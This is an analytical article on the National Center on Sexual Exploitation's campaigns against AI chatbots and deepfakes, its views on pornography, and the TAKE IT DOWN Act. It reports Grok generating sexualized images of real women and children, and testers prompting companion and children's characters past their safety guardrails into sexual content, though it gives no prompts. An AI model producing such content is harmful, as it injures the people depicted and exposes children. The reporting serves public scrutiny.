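# Criticism of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's AI and Technology Campaigns

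## What NCOSE is and what it asks of AI companies

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is an American anti-pornography organization that now campaigns against sexual deepfakes, sexualized chatbots and the companies behind them. Three New York clergymen founded it in 1962, and it was called Morality in Media from 1968 until 2015. Its best-known tool is the Dirty Dozen List, an annual list of mainstream companies and institutions that it accuses of enabling sexual exploitation. NCOSE's *The 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026) dates the first list to 2013 and claims "major victories" at Google, Netflix, Walmart and the US Department of Defense, among others. The group also lobbies Congress and runs a law center that sues platforms. The center and two private law firms represent two boys who say that X (formerly Twitter) refused to remove sexual images of them and profited from the abuse.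 According to NCOSE (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post, did not shield X from certain claims about its reporting tools and its failure to report the images.

A few terms recur in these campaigns. A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered image or video that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act. Nonconsensual intimate imagery, which NCOSE calls "image-based sexual abuse", is sexual imagery of a real person made or shared without their consent, including leaked photographs and AI fakes. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, which is illegal to make, possess or share. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, though people also use general-purpose chatbots that way.

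### The campaigns against Grok and other chatbots

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added two animated characters to its chatbot Grok. Euronews (2025) described one of them, Ani, as a 22-year-old anime girl that could strip to underwear on command. The sexual tone was deliberate, as shown by operating instructions quoted in *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot*, an article in Daily Citizen, the news site of the Christian group Focus on the Family. The instructions cast Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" and call for explicitness "most of the time" after repeated use.

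NCOSE demanded that X remove Ani, an AI companion in Grok. Haley McNamara, then a senior vice president of the group, told The Christian Post that "with minimal testing" the character had described itself as a child and as aroused by being choked (*NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's 'pornified' AI companion*). NCOSE added on the page for its podcast episode *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions* that users could get such material before switching on "spicy mode". It asked supporters to sign a petition and to contact Apple, whose App Store rated the Grok app suitable from age 12. X did not answer The Christian Post's request for comment.

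Reports differed on how easily a child could reach Ani, so the answer is less clear than the campaign suggested. The Christian Post reported that the companions required a $300-a-month subscription, while Daily Citizen wrote that users of all ages could open them in the iPhone app. One X user reported that Ani was still available in Grok's Kids Mode, but that the character at least sometimes broke off when the user claimed to be underage.

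By October NCOSE had changed its demand. Its *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification* (2025) asked for safeguards and age verification, meaning a check that a user is an adult by identity document, face scan or similar means. xAI still offered Ani and had not answered questions from The New York Times about its guardrails. Age verification does not address McNamara's continuing objection that sexualized chatbots foster dependence and distort ideas of real relationships in adults too.

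Meanwhile the campaign had spread to other companies. In August 2025, after Reuters uncovered internal rules that let Meta's chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, NCOSE's *Congress Needs to Enact AI Safeguards* (2025) cited Meta and xAI as proof that Congress had to step in. In mid-October NCOSE (2025) asked OpenAI to drop a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. Character.AI, which several families had sued over harm to their children, then announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats. NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) called on the three larger companies to do the same and to verify ages. McNamara argued that minors should face restrictions until companies can show that their chatbots are safe.

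Character.AI kept its promise, at least in part. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, recorded that the company introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat from its under-18 service. xAI seems to have done much less. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers, partly because it was poor at identifying users under 18.

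To support the restriction, NCOSE cited an earlier Common Sense Media survey, which found that 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions and 52% were regular users, defined as using them a few times a month or more. The survey figures do not measure harm. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes documented emotional and relational harms in both adults and minors, but calls them correlated with chatbot use and describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited. Such evidence can support a precautionary rule, but it is not enough to show that companions generally harm the teenagers who use them.

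The Grok scandal at the turn of the year gave NCOSE a much stronger case. Users on X publicly asked the chatbot to undress women in photographs, and it produced the pictures. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) put the peak at thousands of times an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made three million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. NCOSE's *The Peril and Promise of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the researchers used an AI tool to pick out photorealistic, sexualized images and flag possible children. The figures are therefore uncertain, though they would still be very large if heavily discounted. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, treats all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse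 material (CSAM), a legal conclusion that an automated flag can't establish.

Within days, on January 2, NCOSE (2026) accused X of normalizing the exploitation of women and mocked a "lame PR apology" for sexual images of children. The company had made no such apology, so NCOSE's mistake arguably made the company look better. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that the chatbot had written the text at a user's request and that xAI itself had stayed silent.

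Five days later NCOSE asked the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate X. Dani Pinter, who heads the law center, argued that federal law covers some computer-made CSAM, such as material that depicts an identifiable child. That part of the request looks sound. Pinter also suggested that X might have broken the TAKE IT DOWN Act by failing to remove nonconsensual images, but the Act's removal duty was not yet in force in January. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process, according to FTC (2026) guidance. The Act's criminal ban on publishing such images already applied.

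Pinter also said that X had received warnings, and the record supports this. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent Request for Investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, which privacy and digital-rights groups joined in August 2025, had asked state and federal regulators to act against the "spicy" setting in Grok's image generator.

xAI gave ground in stages. It first restricted image generation and editing to paying users, as WYSU (2026) reported on January 13, by which time Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and Britain's online-safety regulator had opened an investigation. It then said it would block sexualized deepfakes in places where they are illegal, a change that, NCOSE pointed out, left out the standalone app and did not yet apply in the United States. Independent testing supports the complaint about the app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found signs of new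 safeguards on X by mid-January, yet Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. With foreign governments and 35 state attorneys general pressing the company in the same period, there is no good way to tell how much of the change, if any, was NCOSE's doing.

Grok then became the first AI model on the Dirty Dozen List when the 2026 edition came out on March 31. In the entry, reproduced in Our Rescue's *The 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026), NCOSE accuses xAI of building chatbots "to normalize rape, sexual violence, and prostitution/sex trafficking" and dismisses Grok's age gate as a public relations ploy. Our Rescue, an anti-trafficking charity that recommends the list to parents, reads it more mildly, as a reason for caution rather than proof that an app is unsafe for every child. The list also included Mark Zuckerberg, the first individual NCOSE had ever named,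 and NCOSE's *Dirty Dozen List Twist* (2026) gives Meta's chatbot as one of the reasons. NCOSE put Character.AI on a secondary "watch list". Pointer's *Major Tech Platforms, Meta CEO Named in 2026 'Dirty Dozen' Report* (2026) reports that The Epoch Times got no immediate reply from any of the targets.

On April 15, NCOSE (2026) renewed its demands after NBC News found dozens of AI-made sexual images of real people on X from the previous month. The examples NCOSE quoted show women edited into towels, sports bras and skintight costumes. These images may well be degrading and nonconsensual, but they are not sexual deepfakes in the sense of showing nudity or a sexual act, and a law against such deepfakes would not necessarily cover them. In the same statement, NCOSE told xAI to stop giving children access to "Good Rudi", Grok's storytelling character for children, because the character had told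 an NCOSE researcher a sexually explicit story. NCOSE also called for robust age verification and for xAI to remove Grok's ability to generate sexually graphic content at all.

### How NCOSE tests chatbots

These statements rest on informal tests in which a staff member pushes a conversation with the character toward sex and the group describes the result. In the Good Rudi case, the researcher wrote that the character began by offering a "fun childish story" and that, "after some prompting", it bypassed its safety programming and narrated several sexual encounters between two young adults. NCOSE withheld the text as too graphic to post. McNamara ran similar conversations with Grok's adult companions. Daily Citizen's *Zuckerberg, Grok, Messaging Platforms Dominate 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026) reports that the companions went along with fantasies of rape and trafficking and, over "multiple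 prompts", of child sexual abuse.

NCOSE's press statements on the chatbots Ani and Good Rudi give neither the prompts nor the number of attempts, so an outsider can't repeat the test. Other entries on the same list are more exact. A researcher posing as a 15-year-old on TikTok found more than 50 suspicious posts and comments in under 15 minutes, and another found more than 20 childlike sex dolls on Amazon in under 20 minutes.

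The tests do support the claim that a determined adult can get this material out of a character meant for children. For a product aimed at small children, that is probably reason enough to demand a fix. The tests don't establish how often a child would encounter the material without trying. Common Sense Media's own assessment reported weak guardrails and frequent sexual material across Grok, which makes NCOSE's findings more credible but doesn't confirm any one of them.

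### The bills and the argument for them

NCOSE's legislative program is long. NCOSE's *Sexual Exploitation is Exploding via Artificial Intelligence; Congress Needs to Act* (2026) names eight federal bills, among them one to end Section 230 and one, the Kids Online Safety Act, to give platforms a duty of care toward children. Four measures bear most directly on AI:

- The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery and obliges platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request, became law in May 2025, and its platform duties took effect a year later.
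- The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible; the Senate passed it in January 2026, and NCOSE then urged the House to follow.
- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make their developers liable for harm under federal law, and in early 2026 NCOSE was still asking supporters to press the Senate for a vote.
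- The GUARD Act would require age verification on chatbots and set fines of up to $100,000 for providing ones that solicit minors; the Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled it for markup, the session where members amend and vote on a bill, on April 30, 2026.

Only the first of these has produced results that the group has celebrated. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) welcomed the first seizures of web domains under the law. NCOSE (2026) campaigned on the GUARD Act alongside RAINN, a national organization against sexual violence. The AI LEAD Act is perhaps closest to the group's own thinking, since NCOSE (2025) praised it for holding companies responsible for the harm their systems cause. NCOSE also opposes any federal moratorium on state AI laws.

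NCOSE's argument for the program starts from how easy it has become to fake a convincing nude. This once took skill and time, but a classmate can now do it in seconds from an Instagram photo, as happened to a 15-year-old whom NCOSE calls Emily. The group also cites a 26,362% rise in AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, reported by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material. The 2025 count was about 265 times the previous year's, which must have been small, but the increase is hard to dispute.

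NCOSE argues that the companies gain from the abuse because sexual and romantic features hold users' attention, which the companies sell. It also argues that they can't be relied on to restrain themselves, writing in December that "The industry is not regulating itself" (NCOSE, 2025). In its view, punishing individual users comes after the damage, and there are a great many users to pursue, whereas a developer can block a whole class of images before anyone makes one. NCOSE therefore argues that the law should make the firms that enable the abuse bear the cost, as it does with makers of other dangerous products.

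xAI's conduct in January 2026 fits this case well. It put some image tools behind a paywall before it blocked anything, and then blocked less in the app than on X. The case is weaker on what a careful company would have to do. NCOSE argues that reasonable care includes "strict prohibitions on deepfakes, CSAM, and other sexually explicit material". The last item takes in a good deal that is legal for adults to make and look at, and a reader can accept everything the group says about cost and profit without accepting that.

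NCOSE supports some uses of AI. The same article recommends tools that scan children's messages for grooming, software that matches altered copies of known abuse images so that human reviewers see fewer of them, and a chatbot called RUTH that directs trafficking victims to human help. It also promotes AngelQ, an AI browser for children, with a free year for people who join NCOSE's mailing list.

NCOSE's critics object for different reasons, and some never mention the group. Digital-rights groups mostly oppose the bills because they think vague wording and short deadlines will push platforms to delete lawful material. All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19* reported this worry as the removal deadline approached. Sex-worker advocates more often name NCOSE, because it treats sex work as exploitation even when workers consent, and because its pressure on payment companies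 threatens workers' income. Free-speech writers such as Elizabeth Nolan Brown of the magazine *Reason* dispute the group's claims about the harms of pornography and think it uses the language of exploitation to continue an old moral campaign.

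## The charge that NCOSE conflates pornography with exploitation

NCOSE openly treats pornography as a form of sexual exploitation. It describes a "web of sexual abuse and exploitation" and lists pornography alongside sex trafficking and child sexual abuse. Critics call this conflation because it groups crimes with things that adults may lawfully do. Some of the dispute is about facts, mainly whether pornography makes abuse more likely. But much of it is about whether the consent of the people involved is enough to make pornography acceptable, which studies cannot settle.

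### How NCOSE links deepfakes to pornography

Christen Price, the group's senior legal counsel, explained the theory to a Senate subcommittee on May 21, 2025, two days after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The hearing was about AI deepfakes, but Price (2025) began with "contemporary pornography", which she described as the context for them.

Price argued that nearly all men now use pornography, that much of it is violent, and that it gives viewers scripts for sex that leave out affection and mutuality. She said the largest sites had also hosted, and made money from, recordings of real rapes and of trafficked women. Developers then trained AI tools on this material, she argued, and the tools let any man do to any woman what pornography already did to its performers. She called the result a "swift democratization of sexual objectification" and quoted Andrea Dworkin, the radical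 feminist writer, who said in 1986 that pornography dehumanizes women. On this account, a deepfake is wrong both because the woman did not consent and because it objectifies her, as pornography does even to willing performers.

NCOSE published a longer version of the case the same month. In *Not a Fantasy*, Thompson, Rousay and colleagues (2025) accuse Pornhub, XVideos, XNXX and xHamster of building their businesses partly on nonconsensual intimate imagery. Their best example is GirlsDoPorn, whose producers lured young women with advertisements for clothed modeling, pressured them into filming sex and falsely promised that the videos would never go online. GirlsDoPorn's Pornhub channel ran for more than eight years and drew over 670 million views.

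A viewer would have had no easy way to tell those videos from lawful ones. This is a problem for anyone who thinks consent settles the matter, because somebody has to check for it. Thompson and colleagues want the law to require sites to verify the age and consent of the people shown, and one can support that without disapproving of pornography.

They also argue that deepfakes wrong the performers whose footage is used to make them. Price likewise counts two victims, the woman whose face appears and the woman whose body does. Because this argument rests entirely on consent, it also applies when a developer trains an image generator on performers' videos without asking them, even if the output resembles nobody.

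### Where consent drops out

Michael McGrady's *NCOSE CEO Calls Porn A National Security Threat; Urges Federal Obscenity Prosecutions* (Techdirt, June 2026) responds to a newspaper column in which NCOSE's president, Marcel van der Watt, warned that criminals could use sexual images to blackmail people with security clearances. McGrady granted that such extortion is a real problem but argued that van der Watt "falsely conflates" illegal activities with lawful ones.

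James LaRue, a librarian, made a more careful version of the charge in *False Witness*, an essay for an American Library Association journal. He pointed out that NCOSE itself distinguishes pornography, a loose everyday word, from obscenity, a legal category. (The US Constitution protects most pornography made by and for adults, but not obscene material.) LaRue argued that the group ignores this distinction in practice. It took its definition of pornography from a 1969 dictionary, and the definition is broad enough to cover novels and paintings. In 2015 its spokeswoman, Dawn Hawkins, called the Sports Illustrated swimsuit issue "blatant pornography". LaRue was hardly neutral, since NCOSE had put his association on the Dirty Dozen List, but the quotation damages NCOSE's case whoever repeats it. If a swimsuit photograph is pornography and pornography is exploitation, the word "exploitation"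 no longer identifies something most people would want to stop.

*Not a Fantasy* is a better test of the charge than a ten-year-old remark. In places it draws exactly the line critics ask for. Thompson and colleagues define image-based sexual abuse by the absence of "meaningful consent". They reject the phrase "nonconsensual pornography" because, as a footnote explains, the distribution lacks consent, not the nature of the material. They also say CSAM is a separate class.

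Elsewhere the paper drops this distinction. It describes the use of pornography as itself "devoid of meaningful consent" between viewer and performer. It also classes webcam shows and custom videos as online prostitution and holds all consumers partly responsible for the industry's harms. By this standard, a woman who agrees to the filming, the fee and the publication still hasn't given meaningful consent, and it is hard to see how she could.

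This affects what NCOSE asks for. *Not a Fantasy* recommends banning material with a *theme* of image-based abuse, as well as the abuse itself. It argues that tags such as "hidden cam" teach viewers to see real abuse as normal, whether or not the video was staged. It cites a British study of video titles on the home pages of three large sites over six months in 2017 and 2018. About 12% of the titles described sexual violence, and 2.2% described image-based abuse, mostly voyeurism. Titles show how a site markets its videos but not whether the people in them consented, so the ban would also cover consenting adults who act out a scene.

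Some of the statistics have the same problem. To show that deepfakes are spreading, Price counts more than 400,000 search results for "AI porn" on XVideos and XNXX in February 2025. That search also returns synthetic figures who don't look like anyone in particular, which aren't deepfakes. Her count of 170,000 results for "deep fake" on the same two sites is more relevant.

"Conflation" implies confused thinking, which is probably unfair to Price's argument. She holds a considered view, with a long feminist history, that consent does not make objectification acceptable. The charge is fairer against the group's counting and proposals, because a reader who rejects her view can end up endorsing it by accepting them, without noticing.

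Deepfake victims deserve a remedy whether or not pornography is inherently exploitative. Price told senators about Molly Kelley, a Minnesota woman who was one of 85 people targeted by the same close family friend. Kelley had not consented, and that is enough to justify a remedy.

### The test case: erotica on ChatGPT

OpenAI's plan to let adults generate erotica is a very clear test of the theory because the material was fictional text for adult users, with no real person depicted and no performer to exploit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the plan as a way to "treat adults like adults". NCOSE's page for its podcast episode on the plan, *OpenAI to add "Erotica"*, carries a petition against the plan and the podcast's standing description, which puts pornography on the "full spectrum of sexual exploitation".

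In October 2025, NCOSE gave mostly other reasons. In a press statement, McNamara repeated her warning about emotional dependence, called sexual chatbots "data-harvesting tools" and criticized the industry's poorly defined safety standards. She added that adults who use romantic or sexual AI, especially young men, report more depression and lower life satisfaction. She also said that other chatbots had simulated themes of child abuse or pushed violent sexual text on users who had asked them to stop.

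None of this depends on the idea that pornography exploits the people in it. The complaints about dependence and data collection concern consumer protection, and they would apply equally to a nonsexual companion that kept a lonely person talking late into the night. One could call that exploitation of the user, but it would have little to do with the sexual content. The finding on depression is a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out such a companion. The complaint about users who said stop does concern consent, but the consent is the user's, and the remedy is a chatbot that stops when told to. Fictional text about child abuse comes closest to the group's core concern, but a company could prohibit it and still allow erotica about adults.

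A critic of NCOSE's general theory could still accept, at least in part, some of its arguments against OpenAI's erotica for adults. Those arguments support safeguards and perhaps delay, but they don't obviously support the group's request that OpenAI drop the product altogether.

OpenAI gave up the plan in March 2026. According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*, investors and OpenAI's own teams had raised safety concerns. Investors were alarmed after Grok generated CSAM and continued to produce nonconsensual sexual images after a fix. OpenAI also worried about minors, because ChatGPT's age-prediction system was wrong more than 10% of the time. Axios does not give the share of those errors that classified minors as adults, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a small share would mean many children.

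Axios does not mention NCOSE. The group had warned about missing safeguards, so it can fairly claim to have been partly right. But the reasons Axios reports, access by children and legal and business risk, do not imply that erotica for adults is exploitation.

Grok's pictures of undressed women showed real people who had refused or had not been asked. Anyone who defends fictional erotica on the ground of consent has to condemn those pictures on the same ground. NCOSE's theory condemns both the erotica and the pictures, but it does less to explain why the pictures are so much worse.

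### Does pornography cause abuse?

NCOSE's theory would be much stronger if pornography made viewers more likely to abuse someone. Price told the Senate that pornography provides "propaganda for sexual assault", but her figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

Price contrasts a gradual rise in pornography use among American men, from 26% in the 1970s to 34% in the 2000s, with recent studies that put regular use at 84% to 94%. The studies in her footnote sampled Korean men, young Australians and members of American fraternities. Comparing those groups with American men in general can't show how much use has grown. Price also reports that 88% of the most popular videos in a 2010 analysis contained physical violence, citing NCOSE's own briefing booklet. Her list of violent acts includes electrocution, but also slapping and hair pulling, which some couples do by agreement.

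A BBC survey that Price cites is more troubling. Of about 2,000 British men aged 18 to 39, 71% said they had slapped, choked, spat on or otherwise used violence against a partner, and a third of those said they had not asked first. She says the men often named pornography as the inspiration. Their accounts are worth taking seriously, though people are not very reliable judges of what caused their own behavior.

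NCOSE relies most directly on a 2015 meta-analysis by Paul Wright, Robert Tokunaga and Ashley Kraus, which pooled the results of 22 earlier studies from seven countries. People who consumed more pornography were more likely to have committed sexual aggression, both in the United States and elsewhere, and among both men and women. The link was stronger for verbal aggression than for physical aggression, and violent content seemed to strengthen it.

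LaRue replies that NCOSE mistakes correlation for causation. Men already inclined to aggression may seek out more pornography, or a third factor, such as hostility toward women, may produce both. The reply is right but incomplete, because some of the 22 studies were longitudinal, following the same people over time, and they found the association too. Those results make it harder to argue that the aggression simply came first, but they don't rule out a shared cause.

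Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist whom LaRue quotes as a skeptic, later published an opposing meta-analysis with Richard Hartley. They pooled experiments, correlational studies and population data going back to the 1970s and found no evidence that nonviolent pornography was associated with sexual aggression. Violent pornography was weakly correlated with it, but the data could not show whether the material made viewers more aggressive or aggressive people chose to view it. Better-designed studies tended to provide less evidence of a link.

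The two teams disagree less about violent pornography than about nonviolent pornography. The modest association with violent material is probably real, but it is unclear whether it is causal. For nonviolent pornography, even the association is disputed.

One study in *Not a Fantasy* bears more closely on image abuse. It followed adolescents and young adults over time and found that those who used pornography became more willing to share a stranger's explicit images without consent. For other victims, the link depended on attitudes toward sex. Pornography use predicted sharing images of friends and former partners among people who saw sex purely as a source of pleasure, but predicted sharing a current partner's images among people who did not see it that way. One would expect a more consistent pattern if pornography simply taught people to disregard consent.

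As counter-evidence, LaRue notes that while internet use in the United States rose from 14% of the population in 1995 to 79% in 2010, the rate of completed rape or sexual assault fell from 3.6 to 1.1 per 1,000 women and girls. The assault figures come from a national victimization survey, so they don't depend on whether victims went to the police. LaRue concedes that this, too, is only a correlation.

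The fall in rape as internet use grew is still weak evidence about pornography's effects, because internet use is a crude stand-in for pornography use and other violent crime also fell in those years. Pornography could have raised the rate a little while larger factors lowered it. LaRue also repeats a comparison in which reported rapes fell between 1980 and 2000 in the states with the most internet access and rose in those with the least, but hardly anyone had internet access at home for more than half of that period. The trend does count against the idea that mass access to pornography causes a visible epidemic of rape.

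If the causal claim were true, it would justify concern and perhaps regulation. But it would not make pornography a form of exploitation, just as drinking is not a form of assault even though alcohol contributes to a great deal of violence.

### The "public health crisis"

NCOSE's broadest claim is that pornography is a threat to public health. *Campaigners For SESTA See It As A First Step To Stomping Out Porn*, a Techdirt article written during the debate over a 2017 bill on sex trafficking, quotes an email from the group about the "public health crisis of pornography". NCOSE drafted much of a Utah resolution that declared pornography a public health hazard, and 15 other states passed nearly identical versions. No global health agency has endorsed the claim.

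The group defends itself with its collection of research. A 2018 booklet, *The Public Health Harms of Pornography*, summarizes peer-reviewed studies, and Price relied on it repeatedly in her testimony. NCOSE has also asked the US Surgeon General and the Department of Health and Human Services to fund research into the harms. That request is reasonable, and people without NCOSE's commitments also make it, though LaRue mocks it as a request for studies to prove what the group has already decided.

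In *Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States 2026* (2026), the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organization, calls pornography relevant to public health and describes an urgent need for representative samples and studies that follow people over time. It also writes that for many people pornography serves normal functions of curiosity, pleasure or fantasy, while for others it may be related to depression, anxiety, insomnia and other problems.

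"Relevant to public health" is a much weaker claim than "crisis", which implies that pornography causes widespread and serious harm. Researchers have not shown that. But AIBM's view is also at odds with flat dismissals. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, has called the idea that any pornography is a health issue "laughably false", which is more confident than the evidence allows.

### The nonexistent court cases

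Masnick wrote that in an article about a different embarrassment. NCOSE had taken its theory of linked harms to court in Nevada, where some counties license brothels. In the *Williams v. Sisolak First Amended Complaint* (2021), NCOSE's lawyers argued on behalf of three women that the state's legal sex trade gives traffickers cover and so violates the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The defendants included state officials, a brothel, escort agencies and strip clubs. The Las Vegas Sun reported that the suit sought to abolish Nevada's statutes allowing prostitution.

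In what appears to be the same case, Judge Andrew Gordon sanctioned the lawyers for briefs that contained AI "hallucinations", quotations and cases that a chatbot had made up. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes the order at length. Masnick describes the defendants as brothels, but Las Vegas Bistro, the defendant that caught the errors, runs a strip club called Larry Flynt's Hustler Club.

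The errors began when Jason Guinasso, a local lawyer working with NCOSE, used AI to help write a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. The club's lawyers pointed out that some of the sources did not exist. The plaintiff's side dismissed this as quibbling and filed a reply with more misquotations. About a month later it filed an amended motion, which an NCOSE lawyer had drafted. That version still cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and a real case, *Marcum*, for a point it does not address.

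Both citations supported the motion's central argument, that under Nevada law a contract obtained by threats is void from the start. The NCOSE lawyer told the judge that the argument was valid without them. The plaintiff's new local counsel then admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support it.

Guinasso accepted responsibility and asked to bear any sanctions alone. Gordon refused, noting that NCOSE had six attorneys on the case who were supposed to double-check the citations. One of them said at the hearing that they had not read the brief that listed the errors. According to Techdirt, Gordon struck the filings, denied the motion and ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay the club's reasonable legal fees.

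NCOSE's own law center failed to take basic care when it left an invented citation in the corrected version after the other side had spelled out the problem. A single invented citation might be a local lawyer's lapse, but repeating the mistake after a warning is a good reason to check the group's legal citations. The error has no bearing on whether pornography leads to abuse, because the evidence on that question comes from studies by other people.

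## The charge that its campaigns lead to censorship

NCOSE asks legislators and companies to act on its definition of exploitation. It backs laws that make platforms remove sexual material or check who is viewing it, and it presses payment companies to stop serving sites that sell it. Critics say both efforts lead to the removal of lawful speech. Critics of the laws seldom name NCOSE, which was one of many supporters, and the case against the group is stronger when it concerns the pressure on payment companies.

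### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, by the law professor Jess Miers, convicting someone under the Act of posting a real intimate image of an adult requires proof that the poster acted knowingly and caused or intended harm. Prosecutors must also show that the person in the image had a reasonable expectation of privacy and had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts "in a public or commercial setting", and that the image is not a matter of public concern. For a sexual deepfake, they must show lack of consent instead of an expectation of privacy, and that a reasonable person couldn't tell the fake from a real image. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

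The platform's duty begins when the person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a report. The report needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person did not consent to publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If it doesn't, the FTC (2026) can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

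### Why critics expect lawful material to disappear

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote to the Senate with eleven other organizations, including the Authors Guild and the Freedom of the Press Foundation. They complained that the removal duty covers much more than the crime does. For example, a prosecutor has to show that an adult's image is not a matter of public concern, but a person who asks for its removal doesn't.

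Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published Miers's article, gives the example of Anthony Weiner, the congressman who sent sexual pictures to women. The recipients could prove it only by showing the pictures. Under the Act, Weiner could have signed a truthful statement that he had not consented to publication, and the platform would have had two days to remove the evidence.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is also open to dishonest removal requests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that platforms need not check whether a claim is true or who is making it, and that the Act sets no penalty for a knowingly false report. Unlike the similar removal system in US copyright law, the Act has no process for uploaders to contest a removal and get the material restored.

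Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform risks a large fine for wrongly leaving an image up but no penalty for deleting a lawful one. Jason Kelley, EFF's activism director, predicted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* that companies would rely on automated filters, which often flag news reporting and commentary by mistake.

Some of the fears go too far. President Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", which some people took as a reference to an AI video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet. Miers thinks the Act could reach such satire. But the definition Miers quotes covers exposed genitals, female nipples and sexual fluids, and the video showed none of these. A platform might still delete the video on request out of caution, but the missing safeguards would be to blame, not the definition.

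The objection about sex workers concerns the phrase "in a public or commercial setting". Congress presumably meant to leave lawful pornography alone, but the clause refers to what an image depicts and not to the image itself, so a court could decide that anyone who has ever sold nude pictures has already exposed what a new one shows. On that reading, a man who leaked a private video of a sex worker would commit no crime under the Act. The worker could probably still get the video removed, since a removal request depends only on consent to publication, but would lose the protection of the law's main deterrent, the threat of prosecution. NCOSE counts performers among the victims of image abuse, so it has as much reason as anyone to want this wording fixed.

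Miers also raises a risk to the platforms themselves. Section 230 does not protect companies from federal criminal charges. The Supreme Court has held that a general awareness of wrongdoing on a service does not make its owner an accomplice, but a report about a particular image gives the owner specific knowledge. It is unclear whether a platform that then missed the deadline could be prosecuted as well as fined, so a careful lawyer would advise it to delete the image.

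### The supporters' answer and the first months of enforcement

Supporters of the bill prioritize fast removal. In April 2025, NCOSE urged the House to pass it, and the FTC describes the removal rules as a way for people to get such images taken down quickly and easily. An image can spread through a school in an afternoon, so a victim who first had to prove lack of consent or argue with the uploader might get a remedy too late to matter.

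This is a good reason to remove images before investigating the reports. It doesn't explain why the Act provides no way to restore a lawful image and no penalty for lying in a report. Congress could add both without delaying honest requests.

There is little evidence so far about how the removal rule works in practice. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC sent warning letters to these sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, as the duty took effect in May. In the letter, the FTC objects that the site gives people no process for requesting removal, but adds that this is not a formal finding of a violation. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

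Well-documented wrongful removals are just as hard to find. There may have been few, or it may be that nobody outside the platforms can count them. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish their figures and acknowledges that the process could be really helpful to victims, wildly abused, or both.

The same article says the Act may do too little. The duty to find copies covers only identical ones, but an image generator can produce a slightly different fake in seconds, and the victim has to report each one. Miers adds that the law probably applies to AI tools that display such images but doesn't explain what removal would mean for a model that can make the picture again.

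EFF wants Congress to take a narrower approach and build on existing laws. It notes that 48 states already have laws against distributing nonconsensual intimate imagery, alongside older laws on harassment, extortion and defamation. Techdirt's editor takes a similar position on Minnesota's ban on nudify technology, which xAI has sued to block. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps and says people should shun those who use them, but considers the ban far too broad. Social disapproval does little to help a teenager whose classmates already have the pictures. Better state laws might help, though a prosecution takes far longer than 48 hours.

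### FOSTA and age verification

Critics who expect over-removal see a precedent in FOSTA, a 2018 law that made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution and cut back Section 230's protection in such cases. Techdirt's *Those Who Pushed For FOSTA Are Now Looking To Kill Off Porn* names NCOSE as a key group behind the law.

FOSTA has a poor record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought charges under the law's new criminal provision only once. Most of the sex workers who answered a 2020 online survey by the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling said their incomes had become less stable. The survey was small, and its respondents chose to take part. It also can't separate FOSTA's effects from those of the closure of Backpage, a large advertising site that federal agents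 seized days before the president signed the law.

FOSTA is an imperfect guide to the effects of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. FOSTA made sites liable for a whole category of posts, so the safe course was to remove the category. A report under the newer Act concerns a particular image, which should limit the censorship.

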